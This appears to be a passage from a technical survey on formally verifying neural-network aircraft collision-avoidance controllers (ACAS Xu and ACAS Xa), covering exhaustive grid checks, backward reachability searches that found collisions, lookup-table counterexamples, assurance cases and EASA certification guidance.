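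The number of inputs is a much tighter limit, because the grid grows exponentially with it. At the speed of the small network, adding two inputs with 41 values each would raise the time from 0.384 seconds to about 11 minutes. Adding four would raise it to nearly 13 days, and adding six to about 58 years. By comparison, halving every spacing in the five-input grid would raise the time to only about 12 seconds.

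An engineer who checks a single property has to run every grid point that some input in the property's box rounds to, even if the point itself is outside the box. Jia and Rinard define their method this way, but for property 9 they ran only the 60 grid points inside the box. Directions between −0.4 and −0.393 radians are in the box but round to −0.471, which is outside it. Including the points that their definition requires brings the number to at least 90. Running the whole grid avoids the mistake and still takes less than a second.

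The rounding step slows the controller by about 2%. Its effect on accuracy is less clear, because the percentages in the table compare the networks with the lookup table only at the grid points, where rounding changes nothing. Jia and Rinard did not measure how often rounding changes the advisory between grid points. They argue that the loss of accuracy is acceptable because the original system, which rounds in the same way when it reads its table, performed well in simulation.

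The rounding is coarse, though. A direction can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, which misplaces an intruder by about 4,400 ft when it is 56,000 ft away and by about 390 ft when it is 5,000 ft away. A designer who wants smaller errors can use a finer grid than the table's and let the network fill in the scores between the table's entries.

### Searching backward from a collision

Running every case can answer any question about a single decision, but it doesn't show whether encounters end safely. Bak and Tran extended the approach to whole encounters by starting from collisions and working backward in time.

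In a made-up example, a cart rolls 15 ft towards a wall every second until its controller stops it for good. The controller stops the cart at any distance below 25 ft from the wall, and the cart must never come closer than 10 ft. This controller is safe because it lets the cart keep rolling only from 25 ft or more, which leaves the cart at least 10 ft from the wall one second later.

Now suppose the system replaces each distance with the centre of its 10 ft cell before the controller runs. A cart that fails must have been between 10 and 25 ft from the wall one second earlier. In the cell from 10 to 20 ft, the controller receives 15 and stops the cart. In the cell from 20 to 30 ft, it receives 25 and lets the cart roll, so a cart between 20 and 25 ft away will fail. Going back one second at a time, that cart was between 35 and 40 ft away, then between 50 and 55 ft, and so on back to between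 110 and 115 ft. If carts can start from more than 100 ft away, the rounded system is unsafe.

The next step is to replay one of these starts without rounding. From 112 ft, the cart rolls to 22 ft and stops, so the failure came from the rounding. With cells of 5 ft, the controller receives 12.5, 17.5 or 22.5 in the last second before a possible failure and stops the cart each time. No path leads to a failure, so the search ends with a proof.

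In the aircraft version, the system rounds the two coordinates of the aircraft's relative position, the ownship's heading relative to the intruder's, and both speeds. It then uses the rounded values to compute the network's usual inputs, distance and two angles. Rounding coordinates instead of distances and directions gives cells with straight sides, which suit the backward calculation.

That calculation relies on a convenient form of the equations of motion. Written with a heading angle, they contain sines and cosines. Written with the two components of each aircraft's velocity, they are linear as long as the turn rate c is constant:

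x″ = −c · y′ and y″ = c · x′.

The turn rate changes only when the system issues a new advisory, so one matrix M describes each second of flight. If s is the list of both aircraft's positions and velocities, then

s(t + 1) = M · s(t) and s(t) = M⁻¹ · s(t + 1).

The second equation gives the exact set of states that lead to a given set one second later.

The search begins with cells that cover every near midair collision. The possible velocities in one cell span a range of speeds and headings, so they form a piece of a ring. Bak and Tran enclose this piece in a five-cornered polygon, which adds a few velocities outside those ranges. At 1,200 ft/s and with headings 1.5 degrees apart, the polygon extends only about 0.1 ft/s beyond the piece of the ring.

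1. Take the collision cell together with the advisory a that the ownship followed during the last second.
2. Use M⁻¹ to find the set P of all states one second earlier.
3. List the rounded states that overlap P. For every possible previous advisory b, run the network that belongs to b on each of them, and keep those where the output is a.
4. If a kept state lies wholly beyond the system's range of 60,760 ft, report a path from a possible starting state to a collision.
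5. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the parts of P that lie in the kept states, and with b in place of a.

The program continues with P whole if the network outputs a on every rounded state in P, and otherwise cuts P along the edges of the rounded states. The search from a collision cell ends when nothing is left to keep. In principle it could continue forever without reaching a starting state, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

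The time until loss of vertical separation, τ, is zero in every collision. The program treats aircraft that fly at the same altitude separately from aircraft whose altitudes are converging. In the first case τ stays at zero, and in the second it increases by one second with each step backward.

### Why the search misses nothing

Bak and Tran prove two theorems about the method. The first is soundness, which means that the rounded system is safe if the search finds no path from any collision cell.

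Suppose the search found no path, but the rounded system has one from a starting state to a collision. The last state on that path is in one of the collision cells, because they cover all collisions. The state one second earlier is in P, because P contains every state that leads to the cell. In that earlier state, the network gave the advisory that the ownship then followed, so step 3 keeps the state. The same argument applies to each earlier state, back to the starting state, where step 4 would have reported the path. This contradicts the assumption that the search found none.

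The second theorem, completeness, is about repeating the search with finer rounding. When a search finds an unsafe path, the program replays that path on the original system without rounding. If the original avoids a collision, the program halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real collision in the original.

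The proof's main case is one where the original system has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each second of flight corresponds to an invertible matrix, so the whole sequence does too. That matrix maps the ball to an ellipsoid of collision states with nonzero volume. Once the cells are small enough, one fits inside the ellipsoid. Tracing that cell backward leads into the ball, and replaying the flight from there ends in a real collision.

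If no such ball exists, the argument relies on the finite precision of computer numbers. The rounding steps can shrink until they match that precision, and the rounded system is then identical to the original. Bak and Tran concede that this case is less practical.

The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find every unsafe original system, because the process also stops when the rounded system is safe. The original may still have collisions that the rounding happens to prevent.

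### Collisions in the original networks

Bak and Tran applied the method to the original 45 ACAS Xu networks, letting every input vary over its full range. They made assumptions that favour the system: sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

With positions rounded to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees, the search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. The original networks also led to collisions when these paths were replayed without rounding. Four collisions were published in detail, including two from later searches with finer rounding.

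| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Altitudes | Final separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | same | 309 ft |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | same | 254 ft |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | converging | 499 ft |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | same | 471 ft |

In the first case, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. The starting values imply that flying straight would have brought the aircraft within about 490 ft of each other, so the turns did not create the danger. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that it can respond earlier.

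The second case is more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind and would pass about 4,300 ft from the ownship if both flew straight. The system advises a series of right turns that take the ownship into the intruder's path. Safety studies usually compare how many collisions occur with and without a system, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

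The fourth case may come from the way the network receives angles. The ownship has been turning left for over a minute, and the intruder is almost directly behind it. In one second, the direction to the intruder changes from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. The real change is 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumps by nearly 359. In the same second, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and it stays there until the collision 16 seconds later.

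Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause, but they did not test a network that receives the angle in another form. The direction also crosses this line in the other three collisions, but the advisory does not change there, so the jump does not always cause a reversal. A controller that treats left and right alike would also have to switch between them somewhere near this line, although reversing after a long left turn is hard to justify.

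### A proof for fast aircraft

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They rounded position and speed twice as finely and searched back from 3.7 million collision cells. The search took 32 minutes and reached no starting state, which proves the rounded system safe for ownship speeds in this range and all intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s.

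Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search again found a path to a collision. After further refinement, the original networks also led to a collision, at an ownship speed of 964 ft/s. This collision is the third case in the table.

The range of speeds proved safe has little practical use because nearly all of it lies above the 600-knot (about 1,013 ft/s) cap in the ACAS X standards. The rounded system is also safe at the single pair of slow speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. Limiting only the intruder's speed did not help, as the collision with a 390 ft/s intruder shows.

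### How often random simulation finds the collisions

Bak and Tran also tested whether ordinary simulation would have found these failures. An earlier safety study of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so they ran batches of the same size under their own ideal assumptions. They chose the starting positions, headings and speeds at random, with every value in the range equally likely, and repeated each batch 100 times.

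| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

For converging altitudes, 150 million runs produced only about seven collisions. In these cases the aircraft collide only if they meet horizontally just as τ reaches zero, and few random starts lead to that. A single batch would probably have produced no collisions.

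In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the ownship flew at an average of 133 ft/s and the intruder at 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper swaps the slow and fast aircraft.) Bak and Tran give 927.6 ft/s as the slowest intruder speed in these collisions, far above the 390 ft/s in their own example. Either that minimum or their reported standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s must be wrong, because speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s cannot vary that much around an average of 998 ft/s.

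These rates show that millions of successful simulations can miss whole regions of unsafe states. They do not estimate the risk in real traffic, where an aircraft flying at 133 ft/s rarely meets one flying at 998 ft/s.

### What the rounded proof covers

Anyone can replay the collisions on the original networks, and they occur even in an easy test with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. The proof, however, applies only to a system that rounds its state in exactly the same way. An aircraft that ran the networks with a different rounding step, or none, would not have this guarantee. The proof also assumes ideal conditions, so it does not cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who responds late.

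Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, so Clavière and colleagues' objection to such checks applies here too. In the proved speed range, two aircraft flying head-on can close by up to 2,400 ft between checks, more than twice the width of the collision circle. The proof covers every starting distance, so for a path that crosses the circle between two checks, it usually also covers a similar encounter that starts a fraction of a second earlier and is inside the circle at a check. But the advisories in that encounter come at slightly different moments, so its path may differ. Bak and Tran write that enlarging the initial sets would extend the method to continuous time.

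Running the network removes any doubt about floating-point errors inside it, but the backward search still computes with sets of positions and velocities. Bak and Tran start a replay from a point well inside the set because numerical problems can occur at its edges. A proof for certification would need to show that rounding in these calculations never removes a possible state.

### Later work on finite cases

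The backward search slows down when it has to cut sets into many pieces. Bak and Tran give an example in which nine rounded states overlap P and the network's output rules out one of them. The program then follows eight pieces separately. The smallest possible number is three, because each piece must be convex, with no holes or dents.

*CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a continuing project on networks with few inputs that plans to store such shapes in decision diagrams. The open question is how to keep the diagrams small. For example, the union of the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 3 to 5 is the interval from 0 to 5, which takes two limits to describe, but a straightforward reduction of the diagram leaves three limits.

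The binary decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues also represent a finite set of cases, but a program can check a property on all of them without running them one at a time. The program builds one diagram for the situation the property describes and combines it with the diagram of the table's advisories. The property holds if no state in that situation has a forbidden advisory.

Running every case makes it easy to check rules that compare two inputs, because the program can test any condition on the inputs before it checks the advisory. One example rule requires "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches from behind at a lower speed than the ownship. A single box cannot express that condition, because it limits each speed separately.

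## What a complete cover certifies

Once every cell has a proof, or a safety net handles the cells that lack one, the engineer can state the result as a single claim. For individual decisions it reads

∀p ∀τ ∀x ∈ D: φ(x, P(x, τ, p)).

In words, for every previous advisory p, every value of τ and all other inputs x in operating domain D, the advisory that program P computes has property φ. P is the software that runs on the aircraft's processor, with all its rounding, whereas most verifiers analyse the exact formula.

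A claim about whole encounters has different quantifiers:

∀s₀ ∈ S ∀w ∈ W ∀t ≥ 0: s(t) ∉ K.

Here S is the set of starting states, W contains every way the aircraft may move under the motion model, and K is the set of near midair collisions. If the encounter starts in s₀ and the aircraft move according to w, then s(t) is its state after t seconds.

Neither formula contains a probability, and neither gives any assurance about an input outside D or a manoeuvre outside W.

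Published results sound narrower once their input ranges and guarantees are spelled out. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* claims that its hybrid controller gives an advisory that the table stores at a corner of the current cell. This claim covers every distance, bearing and relative heading in the table's range, but only one pair of speeds and τ = 0. It doesn't address collisions. Bak and Tran's proof does, but it covers only fast ownships, intruders that fly straight, and a system that rounds its inputs in one particular way.

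### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can work through the claim one part at a time. Published work contains an example of trouble with each part.

| Item | What to check | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The ranges include every input that can reach the network. | Two studies of VerticalCAS use different domains, and neither contains the other. |
| Property | A network with bad advice could not satisfy it. | A network can satisfy property 1 for ACAS Xu and still advise a needless turn. |
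| Union of cells | The tree of splits leads from the whole domain to the final cells without a gap. | Straight edges drawn inside curved ones left uncovered slivers. |
| Verifier | The program is sound, and not only the algorithm on paper. | Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee against rounding errors. |
| Deployed code | The weights, order of operations and processor match those in the proof. | Image networks changed their answers inside ranges that a verifier had proved. |
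| Remainder | Every refuted or unresolved cell has a fallback, and the switch to it works. | The reported size of one safety net is hard to reconcile with its network's error rate. |
| Motion model | The limits on speed, turning and reaction time include real behaviour. | The first HorizontalCAS proof failed when turn rates varied slightly. |
| Sensors | The proof allows for the largest expected errors. | The HorizontalCAS proof failed with position errors of up to 5% of the distance. |

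A program can check that the cells together cover the input space and that every leftover cell has a fallback. A second verifier can repeat the proofs, so the result doesn't depend on one piece of software. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based engineering tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

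The domain, the property, the motion model and the sensor limits describe the world outside the computer, so more computing can't confirm them. For that, the reviewer needs flight data, test results and expert judgment.

### Faults in the reference table

If the property is agreement with the lookup table, the reviewer must also ask whether the table gives good advice. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues investigated this for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They worked with the system's development team while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it, and tested a version of the table called run 13.

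That version gets its scores from two smaller tables, used one after the other. The first has 698,819 points, one for each combination of distance, relative speed and angle of approach. The second table's variables include the relative altitude, both climb rates and the state of the previous advisory, which together have 928,125 combinations. Multiplying the two numbers gives 648,591,384,375 states to check.

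The method has three steps.

1. For each advisory, work out where the intruder can be so that no near midair collision occurs if the pilot follows the advisory. These are safe regions of the kind that Julian and colleagues later used for VerticalCAS.
2. Prove that an encounter stays safe if the system issues an advisory only when the intruder is in that advisory's safe region. The team did this in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions.
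3. At each state in the table, check whether the table's advisory is safe. If it is not, and another advisory would be, record a counterexample.

The proof leaves speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so it remains valid for later versions of the table. It also requires only a short calculation for each state instead of simulating countless possible flights. Even so, the check took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores, according to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016).

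The 2015 study found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all states, for a pilot who responds after three seconds. The other 97.7% include states where the team could not prove any advisory safe, so not all of them are safe. The 2016 study checked only the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and also found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those states.

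In one example from Jeannin and colleagues, following the advice causes a collision. The aircraft are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and approach head-on at a combined 180 ft/s, so they meet after 22.2 seconds. The intruder starts 1,200 ft above the ownship and descends at 50 ft/s, while the ownship climbs at 50 ft/s. If neither changes course, the intruder drops below the ownship's height well before they meet and passes about 1,020 ft beneath it.

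But the table advises the ownship not to climb. Levelling off at a quarter of gravity takes about six seconds, during which the ownship gains another 155 ft. By the time they meet, the intruder has descended 1,111 ft. The vertical separation is then

1,111 + 155 − 1,200 = 66 ft,

which is below the limit of 100 ft.

Many counterexamples are less serious, because the test assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. When the developers ran some of them through the full system, a later advisory often resolved the encounter. The 2016 study therefore added a second test, which counts an advisory as acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. However, a low count isn't always reassuring, because with a slower pilot more states have no acceptable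 advisory at all, and those do not count as counterexamples.

One of the remaining cases involves two descending aircraft. The intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above the ownship, and the distance closes at only 90 ft/s. The ownship descends at 2,000 ft per minute and the intruder at 3,000. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. The strongest descent the system can order afterwards is 2,500 ft per minute, which is slower than the intruder's, and by then it is also too late to climb. An initial instruction to climb would have kept the aircraft apart.

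The developers traced the "do not climb" example mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and began improving that part of the system. They had found a similar fault themselves through simulation. The counterexamples also became stress tests for the full system. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three further remedies with the developers: penalising unsafe advisories when computing the table, replacing unsafe advisories in flight, or including the safe regions in the score adjustments the system already makes in flight.

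These results show that a table produced by careful optimisation can contain bad advice. Testing the same cells against safe regions as well could reveal it. The results concern an old development version of ACAS Xa, so they do not establish that the current version has the same faults.

### Between the table's entries

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only the stored states. ACAS Xa interpolates between those states by taking a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding grid points, which can produce an advisory that none of those points has.

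| Advisory | Score at one grid point | Score halfway | Score at the next grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Level off | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this made-up example, the system chooses the advice with the highest score. Its advice is to climb at one grid point and descend at the other, but to level off halfway between them.

Christensen and colleagues report that the original table-based systems interpolate too. This complicates the corner rule in *Towards Certification*, which allows only advisories stored at a cell's corners. Under that rule, a network that reproduced the interpolated scores perfectly would fail the cell in the example, but one that switched straight from climb to descend would pass.

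The problem can't arise in a cell where the same advisory scores best at every corner, because that advisory then also has the best weighted average everywhere inside. If the best advisory differs between corners, the engineer has to decide whether the reference is the stored table or the system that interpolates it.

### Using cell proofs in an assurance case

The maker of an aircraft system has to convince a certification authority that the whole system is safe, and cell proofs are only part of the evidence. An assurance case organises this evidence into an argument that connects each claim to its evidence, explains the reasoning, and gives grounds for trusting that reasoning. It can also include *defeaters*, circumstances in which a conclusion might be false.

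*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* describes a 120-element assurance case for its hybrid controller and sets out three parts of the argument. The argument follows ARP4754A, the industry guidance for developing aircraft systems.

The part on requirements defines correct behaviour as matching the table's decisions. The network and the safety net must therefore both reproduce those decisions, and the switch between them must choose correctly.

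The claim in the part on robustness is that the developers have identified and dealt with every situation in which the network fails. Cell proofs are the main evidence for this, and the safety net deals with the cells without a proof.

The part on validation concerns whether the requirements themselves are right. One could argue that agreement with the table is enough, because authorities have already accepted the standard that contains it. The assurance case includes a defeater to this argument, which is that standardised data may not be sufficient. Simulations address this concern by comparing the hybrid controller with the original table over whole encounters.

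Here the argument relies on tests again. Simulations can cover only some encounters, and a comparison with the table won't expose a mistake that both controllers make. The "do not climb" example would look the same with either controller. Jeannin and colleagues' method answers this defeater better because it judges advice by the aircraft's motion, independently of the table. The ordinary software and hardware around the network also need evidence under their own standards, DO-178C and DO-254.

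Christensen and colleagues compared their safety nets, which store single states, with the objectives in EASA's guidance. One objective, LM-04, is to set a limit on how much worse a network might perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits of this kind are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. But if a program has checked every input, no new inputs remain, and the difference is zero. Their safety nets support this argument only for the stored states, while a complete cover of cells would extend it to a continuous domain.

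They also argue that the exhaustive check meets two objectives on verifying the network against its requirements, LM-10 after training and IMP-11 after implementation. EASA's proposed new issue of its guidance splits LM-04 into a limit stated in advance and a check afterwards, and the exhaustive check satisfies only the second part. All of this is the researchers' reading of the guidance, and an applicant would still need EASA to agree with it.

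### Guidance and standards in late 2026

As of early December 2026, both EASA's guidance and the main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft are still changing.

| Document | Publisher | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Concept Paper, Issue 02 | EASA | published in March 2024 |
| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | published for comment on 3 June 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | proposed specifications, published on 10 November 2025 |
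| ED-324 / ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE International | draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information and use cases for ED-324 | EUROCAE | drafts, due on 30 June 2027 |

Issue 02 covers AI that assists people (level 1) or works with them (level 2). Proposed Issue 03 adds level 3, in which a system operates with little or no human involvement in real time. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning. A drone that carried out ACAS Xu's turn advisories automatically would probably belong to level 2 or 3, depending on how closely a person supervised it. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft of Issue 03 until 12 August.

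The concept paper is guidance, while NPA 2025-07 is a step towards formal rules and proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to each field of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

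EASA wants evidence that an AI-based system performs its function safely throughout its declared operating domain. A complete cover provides something close to this. EASA also lists data management, monitoring in service, human oversight and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) names trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation as the four building blocks in the agency's approach. Cell proofs contribute to AI assurance, and a safety net contributes to risk mitigation. Neither shows that a pilot will understand an advisory or respond in time.

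EUROCAE and SAE International, which both publish aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard is ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 (previously AS6983) at SAE. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with an early list of the joint standard's objectives for machine learning. Only three of the existing documents covered more than half of the list.

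EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In September, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Assurance cases written for the standard may need revision once it appears. Gabreau and colleagues based theirs on the committee's work in 2022, and they warn that parts of their argument may have to change.

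### What lies outside the cover

A cover certifies how the network responds to the measurements it receives, but those measurements may be wrong. In the earlier VerticalCAS example, a descent left at least 101 ft between the aircraft. If the measured difference in altitude can be off by 25 ft, the true separation could be only 76 ft. To allow for measurement error, the verifier has to consider every measurement that each true state could produce and prove that all the resulting advisories are acceptable for that state.

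The pilot also does not always hear the network's best-scoring advisory, because ACAS X can adjust the scores to keep the aircraft away from the ground or to coordinate with another aircraft that carries the system. Jeannin and colleagues left these adjustments out of their check, partly because including them would have made it several orders of magnitude larger. A cover that considers only the network's best-scoring advisory likewise misses cases where an adjustment changes which advisory scores best.

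Several intruders cause a similar problem, because a climb that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another, and proofs about each pair don't rule this out. ACAS Xa has a special advisory to level off between several threats, but Jeannin and colleagues did not include it in their model. They also assumed that the intruder flies straight and does not react, so their proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns or carries its own collision-avoidance system.

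The gap between what the cover certifies and actual safety is largest when another neural network supplies the controller's inputs. For example, a drone that estimates distances from camera images might register an intruder at 8,000 ft when it is 2,000 ft away. Both distances are in the operating domain, and the advisory for 8,000 ft has the required property, so what the cover certifies is still true even though the drone may be about to collide.

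A proof that included the camera would have to bound the camera network's error on every image it might receive. Nobody can write that set of images as a box, because no range of pixel values corresponds to "an aircraft 2,000 ft away". Christensen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position.

### Whether the approach extends to larger AI systems

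Dividing the input space into cells does not scale to systems with very many inputs. Splitting each pixel's range in two for a 28-by-28 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, about 10²³⁶. General-purpose AI systems also lack an agreed formal property that a verifier could check. Researchers disagree about whether proofs could still be central to making such systems safe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could. The approach needs a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that model. Closed-loop proofs for collision avoidance already have these parts: the equations of motion, the minimum separation and the program that computes reachable sets. Supporters add that a verifier need not analyse a large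 network directly, because it could instead check a small controller that the network designs or a plan that it proposes.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a model and not to the physical world. An adequate model of some of the most serious dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, would require far more biological knowledge and far more detailed measurements than anyone has. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied to critics in 2025 that guarantees relative to a model can still be valuable, as they are elsewhere in engineering, and that the model need not describe the whole world.

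Collision avoidance offers some support for both positions. Jeannin and colleagues found bad advice using a crude model in which aircraft fly straight and sensors are perfect, and the developers then worked to correct it. But proofs failed after small changes to the assumed turn rates, even though a few equations describe the motion and the unsafe event is defined by distance alone. The success with small controllers makes it more plausible that a verifier could check a small component designed by a larger system. It is weak evidence that anyone could write an adequate model and specification for a general-purpose system.

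Without such a specification, a safety argument has to use other evidence. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) provides templates for generative and frontier AI, including one for evaluation without ground truth, where no reference like the ACAS Xu table defines the right answer.
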